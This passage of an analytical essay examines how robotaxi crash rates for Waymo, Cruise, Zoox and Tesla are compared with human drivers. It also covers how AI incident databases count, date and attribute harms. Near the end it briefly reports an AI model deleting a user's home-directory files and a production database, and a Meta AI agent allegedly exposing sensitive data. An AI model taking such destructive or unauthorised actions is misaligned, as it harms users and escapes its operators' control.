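|---|---|
| Every "maybe" counts against Waymo | Makes it too small |
| Many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would | Makes it too small |
| The human rate for San Francisco includes the surrounding area | Probably makes it too small there |
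| Some narratives omit damage or injuries | Makes it too large |
| Arizona has a lower damage threshold | Probably makes it too large in Phoenix |
| Waymo's service did not run in heavy rain or thick fog | Probably makes it too large |
| About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty | Makes it too large for injuries |

Time of day probably raises Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers'. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. That is consistent with Waymo's cars doing more of their driving at night, but mileage by hour isn't available for either group.

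The effect of speed is harder to judge. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets may have more collisions per mile but fewer serious ones. Without mileage for each type of road, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from where the cars drove.

Empty cars mainly affect the injury figures, such as IIHS's finding of 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, because they have no occupants to injure. Among more severe crashes, Jang found that 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless vehicles, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds on its Safety Impact page that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that air bag crashes have fallen by about as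 much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that fewer passengers can't explain most of the reduction.

All these comparisons are with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues call this a legitimate baseline, but say that beating it doesn't by itself make a robotaxi "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be less favorable to Waymo, but it would require an estimate of how many miles such drivers cover, which nobody records.

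### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers use the same federal crash reports but match them to human data differently. They sort crashes by outcome, such as any injury or an air bag deployment, so they don't have to read every narrative and judge what a reasonable person would do. They then limit the human data to passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and on the types of road it uses, leaving out freeways.

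They also adjust for where in each county the cars drive. Suppose people have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is five. A robotaxi service that does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a rate of 6.8, which is what people would have if they split their miles the same way. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drive there.

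In 2025 Kusano and colleagues extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to Jang's summary, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. Jang's own analysis did not use mileage but gave consistent results. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

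Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark is corrected for unreported crashes. Without the correction, it would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an air bag deployed in any vehicle was also 82% lower than the human rate, with no such correction.

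The reduction varies widely by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and they had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, the benchmark was 169 and Waymo had 88. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, but that figure rests on about three crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time, so the total could rise.

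### The RAVE checklist and who does the counting

The IIHS and Waymo studies both follow ideas from the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for comparing the crash records of automated vehicles and human drivers. Under the checklist, researchers should use the same definition of a crash for both groups and match crashes to the mileage over which they occurred. As Lin and colleagues note, the recommendations also include accounting for geography, road type and operating conditions.

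The checklist recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash, because miles per crash can hide large differences. Suppose one automated system goes 1 million miles between crashes and its human benchmark goes 750,000. A second system goes 500,000 miles and its benchmark goes 250,000. Both systems go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first reduces crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

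Two of the three IIHS researchers and at least three Waymo employees are among the checklist's fifteen authors, so the two groups' methods are less independent than they appear. This overlap doesn't make the checklist's advice wrong, and most of it is ordinary good practice.

Waymo's authorship matters most where outsiders can't check its work. Anyone can redo the calculations, because the company publishes its mileage by location and identifies the federal report behind each crash. But they have to trust the mileage itself, as IIHS did, so the IIHS study doesn't verify it. A small error in the mileage would matter little, because Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the claimed 50 million.

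The narratives are a subtler problem because the operator writes them. In 26 of the crashes that Jang examined, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. The language model, working from the narratives, classified only seven of those crashes that way, despite instructions to consider only the geometry of the contact. Human readers may be less easily swayed, but IIHS also relied on narratives to decide which vehicle struck the other.

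Waymo's page also leads with injuries and air bag deployments, where its advantage is largest, and leaves less serious crashes to the downloadable data. In the 2023 paper, Waymo's advantage was 85% for injury crashes but 55% for police-reported ones. It is reasonable to emphasise serious crashes, since they matter more and the human records of them are more complete, but Waymo's advantage is smaller when minor crashes are also counted.

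### How Cummings reached the opposite conclusion

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, compared crash rates in California between December 2021 and November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that Cummings put Waymo at about 10 crashes per million miles and human drivers at 2.24. These rates make Waymo look more than four times as dangerous as an average driver, but less dangerous than ride-hail drivers, who had nearly 14 crashes per million miles.

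Kusano and colleagues at Waymo argue that analysts should not compare the federal robotaxi reports directly with police databases, because the robotaxi reports have a lower reporting threshold and so include far more minor contacts. In about half of the Waymo collisions they studied, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

The second objection is that a fair comparison should count the human-driven vehicles in crashes, not the crashes, because a robotaxi company's record counts every crash that one of its cars is in. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo calculates that police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

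Cummings's human figure looks like a count of crashes. Multiplying it by 1.8 to convert it to crashed vehicles gives about 4.0 per million miles, close to the 4.10 that Kusano and colleagues give for passenger vehicles on surface streets nationwide. The reporting threshold would account for the rest of the gap. IIHS judged 17% of Waymo's driverless crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable, which would reduce Waymo's rate from 10 per million miles to 1.7. This reconstruction is rough, but together the two corrections change Waymo's rate from four times the human rate to less than half of it.

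The comparison with ride-hail drivers is harder to dismiss because their work is closest to what a robotaxi does. Waymo says no public data on ride-hail drivers' crashes and mileage is good enough for a full comparison. The large gap between Cummings's rate for these drivers and the 64.9 from the San Francisco study supports that view.

Cummings did not rely much on the crash rates either. Land Line reports that she considered them scientifically invalid because the cars had driven so few miles, and looked instead at what caused the crashes. In nearly half of them, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind, about twice the share among human drivers. She attributed many of these collisions to "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there.

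Rear-end crashes can make up a high share of a robotaxi's crashes without becoming more frequent, if the robotaxi avoids most other kinds but can't easily avoid these. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human drivers' cars, although with only 13 such crashes the data are also compatible with no difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Phantom braking could be one reason the first reduction is so much smaller.

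## Can robotaxi companies be ranked against one another?

The IIHS study that compared Waymo with human drivers also counted other companies' crashes. From July 2021 to December 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 159 crashes in all that a person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, Cruise's in 50, and those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 10. Other companies accounted for the remaining 10. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the companies can't be ranked by these counts. NHTSA has also warned against using its crash data that way.

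We can still ask how far each company must have driven for its crash count to match Waymo's rate.

### Break-even mileage

A company's break-even mileage is its number of crashes divided by Waymo's crash rate. If the company drove farther than that, its crash rate was lower than Waymo's. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, so Zoox, with 10 crashes, has a break-even mileage of about 7.8 million miles.

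| Crashes counted | Number | Waymo rate used | Break-even mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, all | 10 | 1.28 | 7.8 million |
| Cruise, all | 50 | 1.28 | 39 million |
| Cruise, driverless only | 41 | 1.28 | 32 million |
| Cruise, driverless only, 2023 | 38 | 1.75 (2023 only) | 22 million |

The first two rows are rough because they mix supervised and driverless operation. Waymo's rate covers only cars with no human driver, but nine of Cruise's 50 crashes happened outside driverless operation, and the federal data don't list any of Zoox's ten as driverless. A test driver can prevent crashes that the software would have had on its own. If Zoox drove more than 7.8 million miles, its crash rate was lower than Waymo's, but its test drivers might be the reason.

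The last row is the fairest comparison for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. To match Waymo's crash rate that year, Cruise's driverless cars would have needed to cover 22 million miles in about ten months, while Waymo's covered 9.1 million in the whole year. Cruise seems unlikely to have driven more than twice as far, so its crash rate was probably higher than Waymo's.

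Some of that difference may come from where the cars drove. Most of Cruise's driverless crashes were in San Francisco, where Waymo's rate in 2023 was 2.44 per million miles, although that figure is based on only six crashes. Using that rate would lower Cruise's break-even mileage to about 16 million, still well above Waymo's total.

California's annual mileage filings can't fully supply the missing denominators because they cover only testing, not commercial service, and only in that state. Nine of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes happened outside San Francisco, so dividing all 41 by its California mileage would overstate its rate. The comparison should instead use the 32 crashes in San Francisco. Cruise would have needed to drive about 21 million miles there to match Waymo's San Francisco rate for the whole study period, 1.56 crashes per million miles.

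Comparisons that don't need mileage are hard to interpret. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes reportable or possibly reportable to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's and 19% of Zoox's. Cruise's crashes may have been more severe, but Cruise may also have had fewer trivial crashes or reported a smaller share of them to NHTSA.

### How much could be chance

Even with exact mileage, a small number of crashes gives an unreliable estimate of the underlying crash rate. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with an exact Poisson interval, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. The interval is the range of averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count.

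The 95% interval for Zoox's 10 crashes runs from about 5 to 18. If the true average were 4.8, ten or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and ten or fewer would be equally rare if it were 18.4. For Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, the same method gives about 49 to 82, or 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. Waymo's interval is much narrower relative to its count, but neither interval accounts for mistakes in deciding which crashes to include.

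To test whether two companies' crash rates differ, we first assume that their true rates are the same. Each company's expected share of the combined crashes is then equal to its share of the combined miles. Suppose that Cruise's driverless cars had covered as many miles as Waymo's in 2023. Each of the two companies' 54 combined crashes would then be as likely to involve Cruise as Waymo. Cruise had 38 of them. A fair coin tossed 54 times will land heads 38 or more times in only about one of every 500 attempts, so chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

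If two companies have the same crash rate, we would expect each one's share of the crashes to match its share of the miles. Suppose Zoox had driven 5 million miles. Its ten crashes would give it a rate of 2.0 per million miles, 56% higher than Waymo's. But Zoox would have driven one-eleventh of the combined 55 million miles, so we would expect it to have 6.7 of the 74 crashes even if the two rates were equal. It would have ten or more about 13% of the time, which is too often to conclude that Zoox was worse.

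Ten crashes are too few to detect anything but a large difference in rates. With other mileages, the same test would find a statistically significant difference between Zoox and Waymo at the usual 95% level only if Zoox had driven less than about 3.6 million miles or more than about 15 million. Between those figures, the data would be compatible with equal rates.

Comparing a robotaxi company with human drivers is easier than comparing it with another company. Human drivers had about 900,000 crashes in the IIHS data, so chance hardly affects their rate, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the company's crash count. When we compare two companies, both counts may be small, so chance can affect both rates.

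### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before their absence means much. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than that.

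If deaths follow a Poisson distribution with rate r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). We want the distance at which a fleet that was only as safe as the average driver would have just a 5% chance of a perfect record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below average, would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The percentage margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths.

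Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the first distance. The test also requires a record with no deaths. Readers can't tell from the headline figures on Waymo's safety page whether the cars meet that requirement, because those figures group deaths with serious injuries.

The 275-million-mile figure also depends on the benchmark. On the city streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. That is about twice the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as a robotaxi company's record also does. With this benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

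Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal robotaxi data for their study period. But average drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none. Waymo's record is therefore too short to establish that it has fewer fatal crashes than average drivers, and other robotaxi companies are much further from having enough data to draw conclusions about deaths.

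### Tesla's crash reports

Tesla's safety record is the most actively disputed of any robotaxi company's. Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company. The newsletter also has the most detailed recent count of the federal reports, listing 43 crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without.

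The total is consistent with press coverage. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, puts it at over 40. The eight crashes in the headline involved the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi that Tesla put into commercial service in Austin on September 3. Only four of the eight involved driverless cars, and the others involved supervised cars in four cities, so even the count for a single model mixes two kinds of operation.

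For most of the service's first year, outsiders could not tell what had happened in these crashes. Tesla was the only company to withhold every narrative of its automated-driving crashes as confidential, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives it had filed by then. At least some later narratives are also public, including one from September.

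For driver assistance in privately owned cars, Electrek found in September 2026 that Tesla still withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area in virtually all of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of their narratives. Redactions also limited what the public could learn about the deaths covered in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

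### Tesla's mileage

Tesla occasionally announces its mileage, but its figures don't all measure the same thing. Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025 and an estimate of more than 800,000 by mid-January. Tesla's next two figures cover only miles driven without a monitor. It announced 380,000 on its July earnings call (Compton, 2026) and one million at a September event (James, 2026). Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million through September.

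| Date | Miles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 700,000 | Paid rides |
| Mid-January 2026 | Over 800,000 | Paid rides (outside estimate) |
| July 22, 2026 | Over 380,000 | No monitor aboard |
| September 3, 2026 | Over 1 million | No monitor aboard |
| End of September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | No monitor aboard (Motorhead's figure) |
| December 2, 2026 | Over 10 million | "Autonomous" miles |

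The last figure, Tesla's 10 million miles, is the least useful. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether it includes supervised rides or testing before the service opened. Dividing the 43 crashes by 10 million miles would give a low rate of 4.3 per million, but the mileage runs two months past the last crash in the count and may include kinds of driving that the crash count does not cover.

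### The critics' case

The best-known criticism appeared in February 2026, when Tesla had reported 14 crashes. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, cites an estimate by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety reports, human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look four times as dangerous. Critics can add that the robotaxis had safety monitors on board.

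Chance doesn't explain the gap. Drivers who averaged one collision every 229,000 miles would have about 3.5 in 800,000 miles, and would almost never have 14. An error in the mileage probably doesn't explain it either, since Tesla's robotaxis would have had to drive 3.2 million miles to match the benchmark. The mileage estimate leaves out unpaid driving, although the crash count includes cars with no passengers. Even if unpaid driving doubled the mileage, the robotaxis would still have crashed at twice the benchmark rate.

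Tesla had to report minor scrapes, including some in which another vehicle hit its stationary car, and nobody has shown that the 229,000-mile benchmark covers the same events. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million miles. Kusano and colleagues listed two estimates of human crashes of any severity in San Francisco, 10.5 and 64.9 per million miles. Tesla's rate is higher than the first and much lower than the second. These estimates are for San Francisco rather than Austin, but they differ so widely that "four times" is not a reliable figure.

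Motorhead's own numbers suggest that Tesla's driverless crash rate went down, which contradicts Motorhead's second criticism, that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage. The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. The nine crashes through July came over roughly 380,000 miles, or about 24 per million. The next 15 came over about 1.6 million miles, or 9 per million. If Tesla's July mileage figure ran only to the end of June, the rate still fell, from about 16 to 11 per million. Late reports could change this conclusion.

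The narratives also revealed crashes in which a remote employee was driving. In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, so a remote operator took over and drove it up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both cars had a monitor aboard and no passengers. Electrek (2026) later reported a third case, in Houston. Motorhead now counts five, and found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

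Loynds writes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because companies file these reports only after a crash. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so we can't tell whether remote driving is dangerous. These crashes belong in the record of Tesla's service, since passengers depend on the remote operators as well as the software. They are weaker evidence about the software's own driving, though they show that it had usually got stuck before an operator took over.

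### Tesla's case

On the July call, Tesla's AI chief said the driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead counts at least six reported crashes involving those cars by then, so whether the claim is true depends on what Tesla considers notable.

The released narratives do give it some support. Electrek, which had criticised Tesla's secrecy, concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the first 17 crashes. EVwire put the average speed at 5.9 mph, and several of the cars were stopped when something hit them. Even a reported injury may not involve an ordinary collision. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September case as a minor injury with hospitalization. The car had driven over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical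 care.

But "zero notable incidents" would be weak evidence of safety even if we accepted Tesla's definition. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, according to the IIHS data. At that rate, average drivers would have about 1.3 crashes over 380,000 miles, and would have none about 27% of the time.

### Which conclusions survive

We can compare Tesla with Waymo by counting all reported crashes, however minor. Tesla had 24 driverless crashes in about 2 million miles, or 12 per million. Waymo had 372 in 50 million miles during the IIHS study, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate is higher than Waymo's unless its driverless cars drove at least 3.2 million miles, 60% more than Motorhead's figure of about 2 million. However, the difference is statistically significant only if they drove less than about 2 million miles, so at Motorhead's figure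 it is borderline.

The two counts also follow different rules. Waymo's crashes date from before June 2025, when companies still had to report any property damage, so the comparison may understate Tesla's crash rate relative to Waymo's. On the other hand, IIHS removed events from Waymo's count that were not crashes or did not happen on public roads, while Tesla's count of 24 is unfiltered. The evidence suggests that Tesla has a higher crash rate than Waymo, but it is too weak to support a firm ranking.

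It is even less clear whether Tesla's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. At the Austin rate, human drivers would have about seven police-reported crashes in 2 million miles. Tesla would match them if seven of its 24 crashes (29%) were serious enough for a person to report. In the IIHS study, that share ranged from 18% at Waymo to 35% at Cruise. Tesla's crash rate could therefore be above or below the human rate, even if the mileage is exactly right.

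Researchers could narrow this down by reading Tesla's narratives the way IIHS read the others. But with only about seven crashes, the Poisson interval would run from roughly three to fourteen, so Tesla would also need to drive much farther. Its fleet is growing fast, so it may do that soon. Outsiders will then need Tesla's driverless mileage for each city, which it does not have to publish, though Waymo already publishes its own.

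## What do AI incident databases count?

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes, but for chatbots, image generators, hiring software and most other AI products, outsiders depend mainly on public databases that people or programs compile from the news. An entry means that somebody published an account of a harm and an editor or a language model classified it as eligible.

### From news story to database entry

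The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are news articles, but court filings, recall notices and firsthand social media posts can also qualify. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five tests that an editor applies to each submission. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or a credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To test the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

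These tests exclude many failures. An outage that annoys thousands of chatbot users is not an incident unless it has a serious consequence. A court case that a chatbot invented becomes an incident when a lawyer cites it in a filing, but not if the lawyer catches it in a draft. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the injury. The database can therefore include an event in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not one in which the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

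If the event qualifies, the editor checks whether the database already has it. Each source document is a "report", and each event is an "incident" with its own number. The editor adds a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation to the existing incident. For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the developer, the deployer and whoever was harmed.

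The number of reports attached to an incident is a poor guide to its importance. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found between 1 and 58 reports for each. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

### How AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor differ

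AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also takes public submissions and reviews them before publication. Its scope is wider because a controversy is enough for inclusion. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two databases on May 5, 2024, when AIAAIC held 905 entries and the AI Incident Database held 657. AIAAIC's entries included a claim that Adobe had trained its Firefly image generator on competitors' images and a report that scientific journals had published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene point out that the journal report falls outside the OECD's definition of an incident and that the Adobe claim may as well. A developer can therefore have a longer record in AIAAIC because people object to its training data.

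The two lists also overlap by design, because AIAAIC had supplied 25 of the other database's incidents. This makes it harder to use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". One language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor counts the event under the most common label. Another model compares each new event with similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

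The OECD's monitor can count the same incident more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a family sues months after a death, the monitor could record the lawsuit as a second incident, while an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the entry for that death. The monitor may therefore count extra incidents for a developer whose cases stay in the news.

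By mid-November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. The last new entry that the AI Incident Database (2026) announced for May to July was number 1618, which is close to the database's total but not exact because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. Much of the nearly twelvefold gap arises because the monitor includes hazards, searches many languages and probably contains more duplicates.

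### Why the yearly totals keep rising

Most people who quote a yearly total take it from Stanford HAI's annual AI Index Report. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite an earlier edition's figure of 149 for 2023. The total grew by about 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Williams and Scurrell take the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. They may be right, but the count could have risen for other reasons.

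More people use AI each year, and journalists write more about it. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach the database. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. We would expect this if the press were simply paying more attention to AI in general.

The number of incidents recorded also depends on how hard a few people look for them. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that four people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Atherton, the database's lead editor, had submitted the most, with 149. By mid-2026 the database's *About* page credited him with 902. The database grew by roughly 950 incidents in that time, so he supplied about four-fifths of the growth. He could only file events that someone had already reported, so the growth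 reflects real reports. But it would probably have been much slower if he had worked half as many hours.

Editorial practices also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with rules added as new cases come up. Editors also date an incident by when it happened, not when they filed it, so past totals keep changing. In summer 2026, for example, they added an incident from that March in which an AI agent at Meta allegedly exposed sensitive data. This delay works in the opposite direction from the other factors, because the latest year is usually the least complete and its first published figure may understate how fast reported incidents are growing.

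The OECD's monitor doesn't depend on any one submitter, and its count has also climbed, to a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Atherton's effort is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend. However, both sources rely on the news, and the OECD switched to classifying events with large language models in November 2024, so its count is not a fully independent check. Together, the two series are good evidence that accounts of AI harm are becoming more common, but weak evidence about whether a given use of AI is becoming more dangerous.

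### Whose name goes on an incident

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity. In an earlier version of its tracker, the *Alleged Developers* page ranked OpenAI first with 14% of incidents and Meta second with 10%, and listed the developer as unknown in almost half. The current version, *AI Incident Tracker*, covers 1,600 incidents, and its overview no longer gives developers' shares.

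The old percentages are easy to misread because they covered only incidents whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported. If all ten had been companies, the eight below Meta would have had to average 9.5% each, almost as much as Meta. More likely, "unknown" was one of the ten and made up nearly half of the group. OpenAI's share would then be 14% of the whole group but about 27% of the incidents in it with a named developer, and a headline could use either figure.

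That reading would also help explain why so many developers seemed unknown. Richards and colleagues found that both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, so the developer was unknown in at most 28.5%. Leaving out every company below the top ten would make the unknown share look larger. The rest of the difference may come from later incidents or different ways of cleaning the data.

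The database lists an "alleged developer" because its editors take the name from their sources and make no finding of fault. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess, so if a lawyer files invented citations without saying which tool produced them, the editor must not enter OpenAI just because most people use ChatGPT. A company's tally therefore depends on whether someone names its product in public. This puts famous products at a disadvantage, because reporters are more likely to recognise them and news editors are more likely to run the story. A model that a scammer runs on a private computer may never be identified. Richards and colleagues found that 9.4% of incidents had no known developer or deployer, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes.

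Developers and deployers are also easy to confuse. They are the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents, including Tesla's crashes. In others, a business builds a product on someone else's language model. One example is an AI-written sitcom that the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned over transphobic and homophobic dialogue. A firm that sells its model to thousands of businesses can therefore appear in the record for products it didn't design. OpenAI led MIT's ranking of developers, but it ranked below Tesla, Facebook, Google and Amazon in Agarwal and Nene's 2024 list of deployers.

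Even a correct attribution may have little to do with how a product performs. The AI Incident Database's page for chatbot developers lists reports of trauma from Kenyan workers who labelled graphic text for OpenAI's safety filters, and an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia. Both matter to a judgment of the company, but neither is a chatbot malfunction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier tracker tagged 51% of incidents as intentionally caused. A developer's count of such incidents partly reflects how useful its product is to scammers and propagandists.

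Incident counts now treat a death and an embarrassing image the same. Weighting incidents by severity might help, but experts don't agree well on severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but this is weak evidence that the models rate severity well, because the reviewers had agreed so little and rated so few incidents.

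### One deepfake or a thousand

Suppose somebody uses an image generator to make a thousand similar deepfakes. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the deepfakes count as one incident if they belong to a single operation with the same people, tools, targets and aim. Editors usually prefer separate incidents if there is independent evidence of different victims, dates or countries. They can also create one entry for the campaign and another for a notable event within it, but they should not create an entry for every post or image.

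Editors can also file a repeated failure under the original incident as a "variant", which means a new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. They need a rule like this because, as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out, a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it seldom makes things up.

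Some cases have no clear boundaries. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not say when the incident began, because nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, or when it ended, because many of the children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the scandal, but each family's case could have been a separate incident. It also has one entry for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Such reports often lack the details an editor would need to separate the crashes.

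Editors have to use judgment even in simpler cases. In 2026 the AI Incident Database gave separate numbers to two reports about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory in one case, and deleted a software engineer's production database in the other. Because the system was the same and the harms were similar, another editor might have classified the second report as a variant of the first, and OpenAI would have had one incident instead of two.

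Small choices about how to file incidents can reorder a ranking. In May 2024 Tesla led the list of deployers with 39 incidents, and Facebook was second with 36. Filing four of Tesla's crashes as variants would have put Facebook first. A crash happens at one time and place, so it easily becomes its own entry, whereas a feed algorithm that misleads millions of people may also get only one entry. Counting incidents therefore favours companies whose products do widespread harm that is hard to trace to individuals.

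Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of the bias in coverage. Even with both, researchers would still have to decide when to split or merge incidents, because dividing by the number of users doesn't settle whether the thousand deepfakes should count as one incident or a thousand.

### Which incidents drew a response

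A company's own account could settle some of these questions, and since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 of the 962 incidents. Only five were public official responses from the developer or deployer, which the editors had originally been looking for. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers, or remarks companies made when asked by a journalist or regulator.

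The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies all said they intended to improve, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

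Incidents were more likely to have a tagged response if nobody knew who was responsible. Those with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Those in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. These percentages mostly measure public outcry, not how forthcoming the responsible parties were, because a tagged response need not come from whoever was responsible. After AI-generated nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, editors tagged 21 responses, which came from the people and institutions around the case and not from whoever made the images.

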